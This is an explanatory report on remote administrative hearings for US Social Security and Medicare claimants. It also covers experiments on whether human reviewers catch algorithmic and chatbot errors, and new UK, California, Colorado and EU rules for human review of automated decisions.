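A claimant who objects in time doesn't have to give a reason. If they object to both audio and agency video and don't agree to online video, the agency will normally schedule a hearing in person. The agency calls this an objection and not an opt-out because it can sometimes overrule the claimant, though it expects to overrule few people. It can require a telephone hearing if video isn't possible and extraordinary circumstances keep the claimant from travelling, if the claimant is in prison without access to video, or if it has banned them from its buildings for safety reasons. An objection also lapses if the claimant moves house, and the agency then chooses the format again.

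Claimants have a right to refuse a telephone hearing but not to insist on one. Someone who has panic attacks in public buildings, for example, has to rely on the agency agreeing to a call or request one as a disability accommodation.

In 2018 the Social Security Administration proposed not letting claimants refuse the hearing format it chose, but the rules that applied until 2024 still let them object to video.

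Between March 2022, when hearing offices began to reopen, and the 2024 rule, about 70.5% of appearances were by telephone, 14.4% by online video, 13.6% in person and 1.5% by agency video. The telephone share was 68% in fiscal 2024 alone, according to *Social Security Enshrines Remote Options for Disability Hearings*, an article by AARP, the membership organisation for older Americans. There doesn't seem to be a newer official figure. The Social Security Administration's *Public Data Files* page, updated in autumn 2026, lists current data on hearings held in person or by video as unavailable, and its figures for them end in February 2020.

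### Claimants who don't reply

From December 2020 to May 2023, 25% of claimants didn't answer the form asking whether they would accept a telephone or online video hearing. The agency generally needed a claimant's agreement to hold a telephone hearing in those years, so people who didn't answer tended to wait for an in-person hearing. Under the 2024 rule, the agency can schedule telephone hearings for them.

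The telephone looks like the default hearing format for people who don't reply, although the Social Security Administration says it has no default. The agency's reason is that it considers which format would be most efficient and whether the facts of the case favour a particular one. A telephone hearing will usually be the most efficient, because it doesn't need a hearing room and the agency can transfer it to any office with a free judge.

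This approach has some merit. One commenter on the draft rule described claimants who would have preferred the telephone but misunderstood the form, and then waited years for an in-person hearing they didn't want. A quarter of claimants would also need a lot of hearing rooms.

People who want to meet the judge can lose that chance if they don't deal with the letter. Amy Marinacci, a Social Security specialist at a Chicago legal charity, told AARP that the chance of a face-to-face hearing is too important "to lose inadvertently because you didn't get the notice". Many of these people are likely to have the most serious difficulties. Savin, Freitag and Borus interviewed 52 benefits advocates in 2025 for *In the last year, it's gotten a lot worse*, and the advocates thought that Social Security's paperwork and telephone systems were hardest on people with psychiatric, cognitive or communication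 disabilities and people without stable housing. The interviews were about access to benefits in general, not this form, but a letter with a 30-day deadline is the same sort of obstacle.

The agency could find some of these people by telephone. Its estimates for the rule suggest that each year it used to make a ten-minute call to about 75,000 claimants without a representative, and an hour-long second call to half of them. It planned to replace both with a single half-hour call.

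### Do judges refuse more claims by telephone?

One commenter told the agency that telephone hearings led to wrong denials that in-person hearings would have prevented. The agency disagreed and noted that the commenter had provided no data, though it had none either. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, had recommended publishing results for each hearing format. The agency replied that it was working on this but that its systems couldn't yet produce the figures. The agency's actuaries nevertheless expected no significant change in the share of claims that judges allow.

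*The Office of Hearings Operations' Use of Video and Telephone Hearings* (SSA Office of the Inspector General, 2022) provides some evidence about the quality of decisions. The agency's quality reviewers checked 480 decisions from fiscal 2020 against the law and agency policy and disagreed with 17: six after telephone hearings, six after in-person hearings and five after agency video hearings. An earlier check of 320 decisions, before telephone hearings were common, found similar results for video and in-person hearings.

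This is only partly reassuring, because the study found so few errors that it could easily have missed a real difference. If the three groups were the same size, the true error rates for telephone and in-person hearings could be about four percentage points apart in either direction. Early in the pandemic, 25% of claimants turned down a telephone hearing, so the sample probably left out many who expected to do badly on one. The agency records only sound, so a reviewer can tell that a judge ignored a doctor's report but not that the judge would have noticed a limp in person.

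Publishing the share of claims allowed in each format, as the Administrative Conference recommended, would help less than it seems, because claimants partly choose their format. Suppose, with invented figures, that 700 of 1,000 claimants agree to a telephone hearing and 52% of them win. Another 100 ask to appear in person and 55% win. The last 200 never reply, and only 30% win, perhaps because they have also lost touch with their doctors. Before the rule, the agency schedules the group that never replies for hearings in person, and afterwards it schedules them for telephone hearings.

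| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 364 of 700 win (52%) | 424 of 900 win (47%) |
| In person | 115 of 300 win (38%) | 55 of 100 win (55%) |

Telephone hearings go from 14 points ahead to 8 points behind, although the same 479 people win and no judge's decision changes.

Differences between judges also make it hard to tell whether holding a hearing by telephone affects the outcome. GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2017) estimated that a typical claim's chance of success varied by as much as 46 percentage points depending on the judge. If the more generous judges held more of the telephone hearings, those hearings would appear to favor claimants even if the format had no effect.

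The rule change on 23 November 2024 might allow a better study. Claimants who never replied didn't choose a format before or after that date, but the format they got probably changed. Researchers could compare them with claimants who did reply, using difference-in-differences as in the Arkansas traffic study. The agency's large staff cuts in 2025 would complicate the comparison if they affected one group more than the other. The agency would also have to release data on who had replied.

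The often quoted figure of 83% satisfaction in the agency's surveys covers only online video hearings, which make up about one hearing in seven. Claimants rated four statements, about the instructions, the ease of connecting, the sound and the picture, so the survey didn't measure whether they felt that the judge had listened.

### Privacy, identity and recording

Under the Social Security Administration's instructions, *Appearance by Audio, Agency Video, or Online Video* (2024), judges run remote hearings the same way as in-person hearings, with some additions.

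Many judges work from home. They must make reasonable efforts to keep everybody else out of the room, including children and pets, and switch off smart speakers. If somebody walks in, the judge has the recording paused, clears the room and then notes the interruption on the record. Claimants should also be alone in a quiet, private place, which may be difficult in a shelter or a crowded flat.

The instructions on remote appearances contain no procedure for checking the claimant's identity. Impostors are probably a smaller risk than they were for ID.me, since the claimant already has a long file with the agency. A judge on the telephone is less able to tell whether a relative is whispering answers. The agency no longer lets a claimant appoint a representative orally during a remote hearing, according to the Social Security Administration's slides, *National Organization of Social Security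 Claimants Representative Conference* (2025).

The official record is a sound recording, even for video hearings. Claimants may not film the hearing or take screenshots, and need the judge's permission to make their own audio recording. Representatives can download the official recording. The Appeals Council can therefore listen to everything the judge heard in a telephone hearing, but for a hearing in person it must rely on the judge's account of how the claimant looked.

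A judge can stop a hearing and continue it later if bad sound or video "materially affects" it, which the Social Security Administration defines as preventing the hearing from proceeding. This definition clearly covers a line that cuts out but may not cover a delay that makes a claimant seem hesitant, even though the court studies suggest that this kind of fault can matter.

### Medicare's good-cause rule

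A Medicare patient reaches an administrative law judge (ALJ) after losing two earlier appeals. Hearings are generally by telephone, according to guidance that HHS, the US health department, last reviewed in December 2021. The hearings office may arrange video for a patient without a representative, or for anybody if the judge thinks it necessary to examine the facts. The patient then goes to one of hundreds of video sites. The judge can decide some cases on the documents alone.

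A patient who wants an in-person hearing must request it in writing and explain why a video or telephone hearing would not be adequate. The judge can grant the request only if there is good cause and the chief judge, or someone acting for the chief judge, agrees.

| | Social Security | Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| If the claimant does nothing | The agency chooses, probably the telephone | Telephone, or perhaps video for somebody without a representative |
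| To get a hearing in person | Object to audio and agency video, and don't agree to online video | Ask in writing |
| Does the claimant have to give reasons? | Only if the objection is late | Yes |
| Who decides? | In effect the claimant, with a few exceptions | The judge, with the chief judge's agreement |

Social Security lets claimants decide for themselves whether a remote hearing is acceptable, but they have to read a letter and answer it within a month. Medicare expects people to argue that a remote hearing is unacceptable, which is harder for somebody who is ill and has no lawyer. But its rule gives people without a representative a better chance of a video hearing, which Social Security's rule does not do.

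### Disputed pain and a missing scan

Social Security might refuse the claim of a cleaner with back pain and depression, whose scans show very little, because it doubts that the pain stops her working. If she objects to a remote hearing in time, she can see the judge in person without giving a reason. If she misses the deadline because her depression kept her from opening the letter, her hearing will probably be by telephone. Once she learns that she missed the deadline, she can still object by showing good cause, and the agency has to take her mental and physical limitations into account.

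The agency argues that meeting a claimant in person wouldn't settle much, because its judges don't assess her credibility. They assess how intense, persistent and limiting her symptoms are, using all the evidence. That is a fair description of the legal test, but when the scans show little, the judge still has to decide how far to believe her. David Camp, who heads the main organisation of claimants' representatives, told AARP that nearly all claimants are comfortable on the telephone, and that the exceptions are cases where a judge needs to see a tremor or a limp. Pain and depression are harder to see. A claimant who sits still for an hour may look healthier than she is, and another may be too anxious to speak in a hearing room but talk freely at home. A claimant can guess better than the agency which of these applies to her, which is an argument for letting her choose the type of hearing.

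The agency's reply to another commenter helps her case. That commenter had cited the finding that asylum seekers did worse by video, and the agency answered that asylum hearings are different, partly because applicants often have few documents and depend on their testimony. A disability claimant with a thin medical file is in much the same position.

Suppose that she is older and is disputing a Medicare insurer's decision to stop paying for the nursing care she received after a fall. To meet the judge in person, she has to show that a telephone or video hearing would be inadequate. The judge could reasonably refuse a request based on her pain, because the question is how she was in the week when the insurer stopped paying, and she may have recovered or got worse since. A call with the physiotherapist who treated her that week would probably be more useful than a meeting months later.

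The second claimant's problem is a scan that the hospital never sent. A telephone hearing should be good enough for her under either system, and a decision on the documents might be too, once the scan arrives. Seeing the file before the hearing matters more than the format, because she may be the only person who knows that something is missing. The Social Security Administration gives claimants the same access to the file in every hearing format, and its judges are supposed to look fully into the issues and can adjourn if important evidence is missing. Some judges can now use software called IMAGEN to review medical files, but it can't analyse a scan that isn't in the file.

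Claimants normally have to submit evidence, or tell Social Security about it, at least five business days before the hearing. Medicare patients who appeal generally have to say when new evidence will arrive and why they didn't send it earlier. At a telephone hearing, a patient can't hand the judge a new scan, so she or her representative has to upload or post it. If the judge waits a few days for the post, they will see the same scan they would have been handed in person.

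## Experiments on whether reviewers catch an algorithm's mistakes

Someone who reviews an automated decision starts with the software's answer on the screen, whereas a Social Security judge hears a claim afresh. If reviewers simply accept that answer, it makes little difference whether they hold the review by telephone or in person. Researchers have tested how well people correct software, usually by giving them advice that is sometimes wrong, and most of the results are discouraging.

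### Ben Green's case against relying on human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that called for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasized officials' discretion to depart from the algorithm, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argued that all of these policies assumed, without evidence, that people can tell a good output from a bad one.

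The research that Green cited showed people both trusting algorithms too much and overriding them badly. London police using live facial recognition believed the computer's matches about three times as often as the matches were correct. American judges often overrode an algorithm's advice to release defendants, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. The usual remedies didn't work well. In some experiments, explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and training reduced automation bias but didn't remove it.

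Green's explanation is that agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check it. Judging someone else's prediction can be harder than making your own. Green also thought that oversight rules protect the wrong people. When Detroit police arrested a man because of a false face match, the police chief and the software companies blamed the investigators, even though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

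Green wanted "institutional oversight" instead. An agency would first have to explain in writing why it should use the algorithm and show by experiment that its staff could oversee it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan, much as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, must approve new surveillance technology. Green would ban some uses outright and leave decisions that need a lot of individual judgment to people, unless the algorithm was trustworthy and rigorous research showed that it helped them. Green thought too much human involvement could worsen routine decisions made with a trustworthy algorithm.

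This seems most convincing for predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, because the reviewer can't look up the answer. The HMRC official in the Edwards case instead had to decide whether the family was in Britain, which a school or payroll record could have shown. Green also noted an exception, in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a risk tool's errors.

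Most of this evidence concerns people who check an algorithm's outputs as it produces them. Green expected review on request to work little better, because it puts the burden on the person already harmed and because reviewers judge algorithms badly. But people who object are more likely than average to have received a wrong decision, so a mediocre reviewer can do much more good on their cases than on typical ones.

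### Errors caught and errors added

Suppose an organisation reviews 1,000 contested decisions, of which 100 are wrong. The reviewer corrects 30% of the wrong decisions, or 30, but also wrongly changes 5% of the 900 right ones, or 45. The number of wrong decisions rises from 100 to 115.

Review reduces the number of errors only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice, calls these two kinds of change "corrective override" and "detrimental override". If W decisions are wrong and R are right, and the reviewer changes a share c of the wrong ones and a share a of the right ones, review reduces errors when cW > aR. For example, if 100 of 1,000 decisions are wrong, and the reviewer changes 30% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones, they correct 30 errors and introduce 45. To correct as many errors as they introduce,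 they would have to change 45% of the wrong decisions.

The result also depends on how many decisions were wrong to begin with. Here is the same reviewer with different queues:

| Wrong decisions among 1,000 | Errors caught | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12 | 48 | 76 |
| 100 | 30 | 45 | 115 |
| 200 | 60 | 40 | 180 |
| 600 | 180 | 20 | 440 |

This reviewer does more good than harm once about one in seven decisions is wrong. The last row is close to the experience of HMRC, which eventually confirmed 59% of the suspended Child Benefit claims as eligible. Even in that row, the reviewer leaves 420 families without money they are owed. These figures hold only if the reviewer's habits stay the same, but a reviewer who knows that most decisions in the queue are wrong would probably change more of them.

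The two kinds of error may not matter equally. People usually contest decisions that took something away, so a reviewer who catches an error restores a payment to someone entitled to it, while a reviewer who adds an error grants one to someone who isn't. If wrongly stopping a payment is twice as bad as wrongly continuing it, the 30 errors caught in the first example count as 60 and outweigh the 45 added. An agency that makes this judgment should say so openly, because otherwise it can be hard to tell a generous reviewer from an accurate one.

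The reversal rate doesn't help here. The reviewer in the first example changes 75 decisions and is wrong in 45 of them, but a 7.5% reversal rate looks reasonable when 10% of the algorithm's decisions are wrong. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends counting machine errors that reviewers correct, machine errors they accept, correct outputs they change and unclear cases they pass to someone else.

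### Benefits caseworkers and a chatbot

Between May and July 2025, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026, *LLMs in social services*) tested 125 caseworkers on SNAP, the US food assistance programme once called food stamps. The caseworkers worked for non-profit organisations in Los Angeles that help people apply. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions online about written descriptions of clients, and the researchers asked them not to use Google or other tools. Thirty-one caseworkers saw only the descriptions and questions. The other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggestion for each question, and the researchers controlled how often the suggestions were right, from 53% to 100% of the time.

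Caseworkers without a chatbot got 49% right. Those with the worst chatbots got 57% right, and those with the best, which were right at least 96% of the time, got 76%. The suggestions helped on average, but caseworkers with the best chatbots would have done much better by copying every suggestion.

The results for individual questions say more about catching mistakes. On the 35 questions that some caseworkers saw with a wrong suggestion, these were the shares of right answers:

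| | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 questions | 38% | 73% | 18.5% |
| Easy questions (4) | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Hard questions (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% |

Wrong suggestions reduced caseworkers' accuracy most on the easy questions, which most caseworkers would have answered correctly on their own. There were only four easy questions, so the exact figures are uncertain.

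Caseworkers reached the right answer less than a fifth of the time when the chatbot's suggestion was wrong, and a wrong answer 27% of the time when it was right. At those rates, reviewing the suggestions would give better results than accepting them all only if more than about 59% were wrong. The caseworkers seem not to have known how good their chatbot was, as the correlation between its accuracy and their opinion of it was 0.04. They said they followed it about 70% of the time, and this hardly varied with its quality.

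The conditions resemble file-only review but are harder in some ways. The questions came from mistakes that auditors often find, and the caseworkers said only about half were like their daily work. The caseworkers also couldn't look up the rule, which a reviewer of a contested decision ought to be able to do. But they answered one question at a time with all the facts in front of them, whereas an official with a bundle of bank statements has to find the relevant facts first.

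### Hiring and lending with biased advice

In a 2023 online experiment, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would resist discriminatory advice (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The 1,411 participants worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or played a game about repaying money. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of the people they chose had done.

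A third of the professionals chose without help. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both, favouring men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed the plus or minus each applicant got for gender.

The professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they had somewhat favoured women and Germans. The fair AI removed the preference for women but not the bias over nationality. The generic AI made the professionals discriminate against women.

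The reviewers didn't follow either AI very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points better, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, meaning reluctance to use an algorithm's advice, and report no automation bias. People can ignore most of a system's advice and still end up with its prejudice, because a weak influence in the same direction adds up over thousands of choices.

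EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is "insufficient to prevent discrimination". That seems right for people choosing quickly between short profiles, but the experiment didn't test whether they could catch factual errors. The generic AI predicted the applicants' results more accurately, so participants who followed it could expect to earn more, and following it was a mistake only by the standard of equal treatment. In interviews with 13 participants, people said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, which suggests that a reviewer's employer may matter as much as their ability or training. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI.

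### Untrained reviewers and false face matches

Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition*, reported more encouraging results on catching errors. They took pairs of photographs that four commercial face recognition programs had wrongly matched at three security settings. A stricter setting produces fewer false matches, but the faces in those that remain look more alike. The researchers asked 801 untrained volunteers to compare 12 pairs each on an iPad, nine showing different people and three showing the same person. The volunteers had no time limit and didn't see the software's decisions.

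The reviewers spotted about 91% of the false matches at the loosest setting and 79% at the strictest. But they recognised only 67% of the true matches, if "I am not sure" counts as a rejection. At those rates, human review would reduce the total number of errors only if more than roughly a quarter of the matches were false (closer to 30% at the strictest setting). In most identity checks the share of false matches is far lower, so the reviewers would mainly turn away honest people.

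The researchers chose the hardest pairs, and volunteers who kept seeing photographs of two different people may have come to expect them, so real reviewers might recognise more true matches. But real reviewers would also see worse photographs than those in the experiment, which were sharp and evenly lit, unlike many of the selfies that people sent to ID.me. The volunteers' performance also varied between programs that were about equally accurate. At the strictest setting, they accepted nearly twice as many false matches from some programs as from others. An organisation that plans to have people check its software would benefit from testing the reviewers and the software together before buying it.

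The harm from a wrong rejection depends on what happens next. If the reviewer can ask for a second document, a wrong rejection delays an honest person by a few minutes, while a missed false match could lead to an arrest. A review that adds many small errors but catches a few very serious ones can be worthwhile even though the total number of errors rises.

### Child protection teams that used an algorithm well

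The best evidence that people can add something to an algorithm comes from American child protection. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681 in a county where teams of about five social workers discuss reports of possible abuse or neglect. They can send an investigator to only some of the families. For a random set of families, the team could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely a child was to enter foster care within two years.

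Children had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries if the team handling their family's case had access to the score. The teams investigated about as many families as before, but chose them better. They didn't simply follow the score. Notes of their discussions suggest that the score saved them from searching through the family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed since. The gains came mostly in complicated cases, including those where the workers had written that they were unsure.

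The trial compared teams with and without the algorithm, so it directly shows that the software helped people. It is less certain that people also improved on the software, because legal and practical obstacles ruled out testing the software on its own. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what it would have decided, and found that the teams would probably have protected children better and more fairly than the software alone.

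Unlike in the other experiments, the workers had information that the algorithm lacked, such as the latest allegation, and they discussed each case with colleagues. The score was also only a prediction, and the team made the decision, whereas a reviewer who overturns a contested decision has to say that the organisation was wrong. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, reports that some judges also did better than the algorithm's recommendations, although many overrides made things worse.

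The most important difference for remote review is probably that the social workers had information the software lacked. The teams got it from call notes and records, without meeting the family. A reviewer who has the school's letter or the therapist's notes may catch a mistake just by reading them, while one who has only the software's data has to analyze that data better than the software did.

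### Explanations, time and judging first

The plus and minus signs beside each applicant in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment didn't help reviewers spot bad outputs, though designers often hope explanations will. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested tutors and online participants on decisions about tutoring. Wrong suggestions misled people whether they saw a bare label, written reasons or highlighted passages. With only the label, the tutors made the same kind of mistake as the AI 66% of the time and the online participants 75.5%. When the AI gave written reasons, the tutors no longer did significantly better than the online participants, possibly because a fluent argument can persuade even people who know the subject.

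Showing reviewers the evidence seems more useful. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied reviewers checking debt cases in which a court may rule against someone who hasn't responded. An assistant that cited the relevant documents raised reviewers' accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, cut their time per item by more than 25%, and reduced their mistakes about the debtor's address by 48%. An address is easy to verify once a reviewer has the right page, so the result may not carry over to questions of judgment.

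That study also shows that faster review isn't always worse, because the assistant saved reviewers some of the searching. In Gosciak and colleagues' experiment, people took a median of 37 seconds a question with suggestions and 38 seconds without them. The experiment didn't vary how much time people had, so the figures don't show whether more time would have helped. But 37% of the participants failed a check on whether they were reading the instructions closely.

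At work, rules about disagreeing with an algorithm may put as much pressure on reviewers as lack of time does. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), a study of how governments describe their algorithms in public registers, a participant worried that caseworkers using a benefits tool might avoid disagreeing with it because they were short of time and had to justify each disagreement in writing. This is one person's concern, not a measured effect, but it fits what the Dutch regulator reported about the Polish employment service.

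Reviewers can also form an opinion before they see the machine's answer. In two experiments in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), people judged defendants and received advice from a supposed AI either before or after their own judgment. Wrong advice affected their judgments, particularly when they saw it first. Green had also thought that having reviewers judge first was promising, though unlikely to solve the whole problem.

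Writing down an answer before seeing the AI's may work less well for reviewers who are unsure. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered a question and then saw the AI's prediction. When the two differed, the least confident people switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time and the most confident 35.9%. The result is modest, because the study had only 27 participants and the researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, but it suggests that a first answer protects a reviewer mainly if they have enough evidence to believe it.

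Hiding the software's answer from the reviewer is also harder once a decision is in dispute. A parent who writes to HMRC will say that the payments have stopped, so the reviewer learns the outcome from the letter. The organisation could still hold back the risk score and the software's reasons until the reviewer has read the evidence.

### What reviewers could see

Many of these reviewers worked much as a remote reviewer does, from a screen and without talking to anyone involved:

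| Experiment | Reviewers | What they worked from | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gosciak and colleagues | 125 caseworkers | Written case details and a question | Online |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | 1,411 professionals | Short profiles of two applicants | Online |
| Edakoth and colleagues | 801 volunteers | Two photographs | iPads at research events |
| Grimon and Mills | Teams of about five social workers | Call notes and family records | Daily team meetings |

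None of these experiments varied the format of the review or whether the reviewer could speak to the person affected. They therefore can't show whether the low rates of catching mistakes are specific to file-only review or would be just as low with a telephone call or a meeting.

An agency could test whether a call helps reviewers catch an algorithm's mistakes by randomly assigning contested decisions to a file-only review or to the same review with a ten-minute call. It would need to establish the right answers from records the reviewers hadn't used, such as later payroll data, and count the errors that reviewers caught and added in each group. The call might well increase both numbers. A mother who explains that her family came home by ferry would help the reviewer catch an error, but a confident caller with a false story might persuade the reviewer to add one.

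## What current laws require of the human reviewer

Unlike the caseworkers and volunteers in those experiments, an organisation that reviews a real decision often has legal duties to the person affected, and several of these duties are new. Britain replaced its version of the GDPR's Article 22 in February 2026. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the Platform Work Directive into national law. It covers people who get work through an app, such as drivers and couriers. In California and Colorado, rules on automated decisions take effect on 1 January 2027.

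None of these four laws requires a hearing or specifies where the reviewer must be. Only the directive entitles the affected person to talk to someone, who need not be the reviewer.

| | UK | California | Colorado | Platform Work Directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | Any human acting for the organisation | Somebody who understands the software's output | Somebody the company designates and trains | The platform |
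| What must they consider? | Not specified | The output and other relevant information | Relevant primary evidence that is available | Not specified |
| Can they change the result? | Not specified | Yes | Yes | The platform must correct a decision that infringed the worker's rights |
| How can the person take part? | By making "representations", in no set form | By sending information | By explaining the objection and sending evidence (August draft rules) | By talking to a contact person and asking for a review |
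| Deadline for the review | None | Normally 45 days | 45 days (October draft rules) | Two weeks |
| Reviewer's location | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

### Britain's replacement for Article 22

The old Article 22 prohibited solely automated decisions with significant effects, with three exceptions. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, British organisations may make such decisions for most purposes. They must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations about it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, still need the person's explicit consent or a narrow public-interest justification.

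A decision is solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. For ordinary organisations, Parliament didn't apply the word "meaningful" to the human who steps in afterwards, so a company could argue from the text that any employee will do. Police and other law enforcement bodies can skip the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but they must then reconsider the decision with meaningful human involvement. A court might well expect meaningful review from every organisation. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from London's local government technology office and the law firm Shoosmiths, also says human review should be timely, meaningful and competent.

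The Act sets no deadline, but ministers can add one by regulation. They can also specify how organisations must provide the safeguards, so they could require a telephone call without a new Act.

### What the ICO found in recruitment

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, asked employers how they used software that scores job applicants. Most said the software only supported managers' decisions. But the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports evidence that managers with a lot of applications looked at the high scorers and were unlikely to read the low scorers' answers.

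In the ICO's case study, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every score, but reads only the green applications and perhaps some amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked to reject them. One vacancy can therefore produce both solely automated decisions and decisions with meaningful human involvement, and the rejected candidates are the least likely to have had a human consider their applications.

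Under the ICO's test, somebody must be able to exercise real influence before the decision takes effect, with the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. People who designed the scoring system don't count, because they did their work before anybody applied. HMRC's suspensions of Child Benefit predate the new Act, but they would probably not meet this test.

Employers can either involve a human meaningfully in the decision about every candidate or accept that some decisions are automated and apply the safeguards. Suppose 500 people apply for a job and the tool marks 400 of them red. Reading each red application for five minutes would take a manager about 33 hours. If the employer relies on the safeguards instead and 20 people contest their rejection, reviewing those cases for 15 minutes each takes five hours, but nobody looks at the other 380.

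Both options are better for candidates than the arrangement the ICO found, because an employer who wrongly believes a manager made the decision won't tell rejected candidates they can contest it.

The ICO's older guidance had already ruled out a "rubber stamp". Its draft guidance on the new Act, which was open for consultation when the ICO published these findings, explains the test in more detail.

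### California's human appeal

California's rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in areas such as employment, housing, education, financial services and healthcare. Companies already using such technology must comply by 1 January 2027, according to *Automated Decisions: State Requirements And Federal Challenges* (2026), a briefing on the Legal 500 website. As in Britain, a company can stay outside the rules by having a qualified human take part in the decision. That person must understand the output, consider the relevant information and have authority to change the result. The rules apply only to businesses covered by the state's privacy law, according to Zweifel-Keegan (2026) in *A view from DC*, so many small employers and landlords are exempt.

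People can normally opt out of a covered decision, which means that somebody has to decide their case another way. A company doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it provides an appeal to a qualified human reviewer. (Some hiring and employment decisions have separate, narrower exceptions.)

The company therefore chooses whether people can avoid the software or only object to it afterwards. The experiments on automation bias suggest that this choice matters, because someone who opts out should get a decision from a person who has never seen the software's answer, while an appeal reviewer has to examine that answer. An appeal has the advantage that people don't need to predict that the software will get their case wrong, and few job applicants would know enough to opt out in advance.

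### Colorado's definition of a meaningful review

Colorado passed an AI law in 2024 that never took effect, and replaced it in May 2026 with *Senate Bill 26-189*, which has the most detailed definition of a reviewer among the four laws. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to approve, modify or override the decision, consider the available relevant primary evidence, and not "default to the system output". They must also know the output's purpose, its limits and the main factors that produced it. Uber could not show most of these things about its team in Kraków.

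*Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026), by the law firm BCLP, explains that a company can't avoid the law just by having a human check each output. The law applies if a score or ranking had more than a trivial influence on the decision. A rejected applicant in Colorado can therefore ask for a review even if a manager read the application carefully, whereas in Britain that manager's involvement would remove the right.

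However, Colorado requires companies to provide a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". To clarify this phrase, the state's Department of Law published draft rules in August 2026, revised them in October and adopted a final version on 19 November. The final rules take account of the potential harm to the person, the cost and feasibility of a review and the availability of qualified staff, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). A company that refuses a review must justify the refusal with specific evidence. The October draft also presumed that a review was reasonable when a decision severely and irreversibly denied somebody a basic need, such as food, shelter or necessary medical care.

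The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), included three examples that show how much the work can vary:

- A landlord's software recommends not renewing a lease because of past violations. The tenant sends proof that an investigation cleared them. The software never had this information, so the reviewer must read the evidence.
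- Another tenant has no violations and has always paid on time, but the software still predicts that they won't pay. The reviewer should examine the software, and if the company can't fix it, decide the case afresh from the tenant's evidence.
- A shop's software refuses somebody a credit card. The reviewer finds that it worked properly and that the applicant's credit score was too low. The reviewer can stop there.

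The last example seems too lenient. If the applicant's score is low because of somebody else's debts, the refusal is wrong even though the software worked as designed. The law lets people correct inaccurate personal data, but it doesn't require companies to correct scores, so the applicant would have to find the mistaken debt behind the score. A reviewer might find it for them by asking one question about the score.

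The August draft also treated a full reversal as a sign that the review had been meaningful. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that people at the October hearing on the rules disagreed about whether to judge a review by its independence and quality or by whether the outcome changed. Independence and quality are the better standard, because a reviewer could reverse every decision without examining any of them. They are also harder to check from outside. To make such checks possible, the August draft required a record of who did the review, their training, the times, the evidence available and the written reasons.

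The October draft comes closest to addressing distance. According to Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026), it lets an outside company do the review if the contract stops the company that made the decision from influencing individual results. Such a reviewer could be in another state and never speak to the person affected. Software that scores or ranks people may not perform the review, but simpler tools may summarise the file. A summary can still influence the reviewer by leaving something out, and the person affected has no right to correct it, as parties do in the American Arbitration Association's AI process.

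### Who can use the Colorado right, and when

Colorado's law doesn't cover content moderation, fraud prevention (including identity checks) or work that creates no employment relationship. Its review duties also don't apply to organisations under the federal health privacy law, which include health insurers, except when they act as employers. The state's Department of Law says the law doesn't cover state and local governments either. A freelance Uber driver flagged for fraud, a suspended TikTok user, a Medicare Advantage patient and a benefits claimant who failed a selfie identity check would probably have no right to a review under it.

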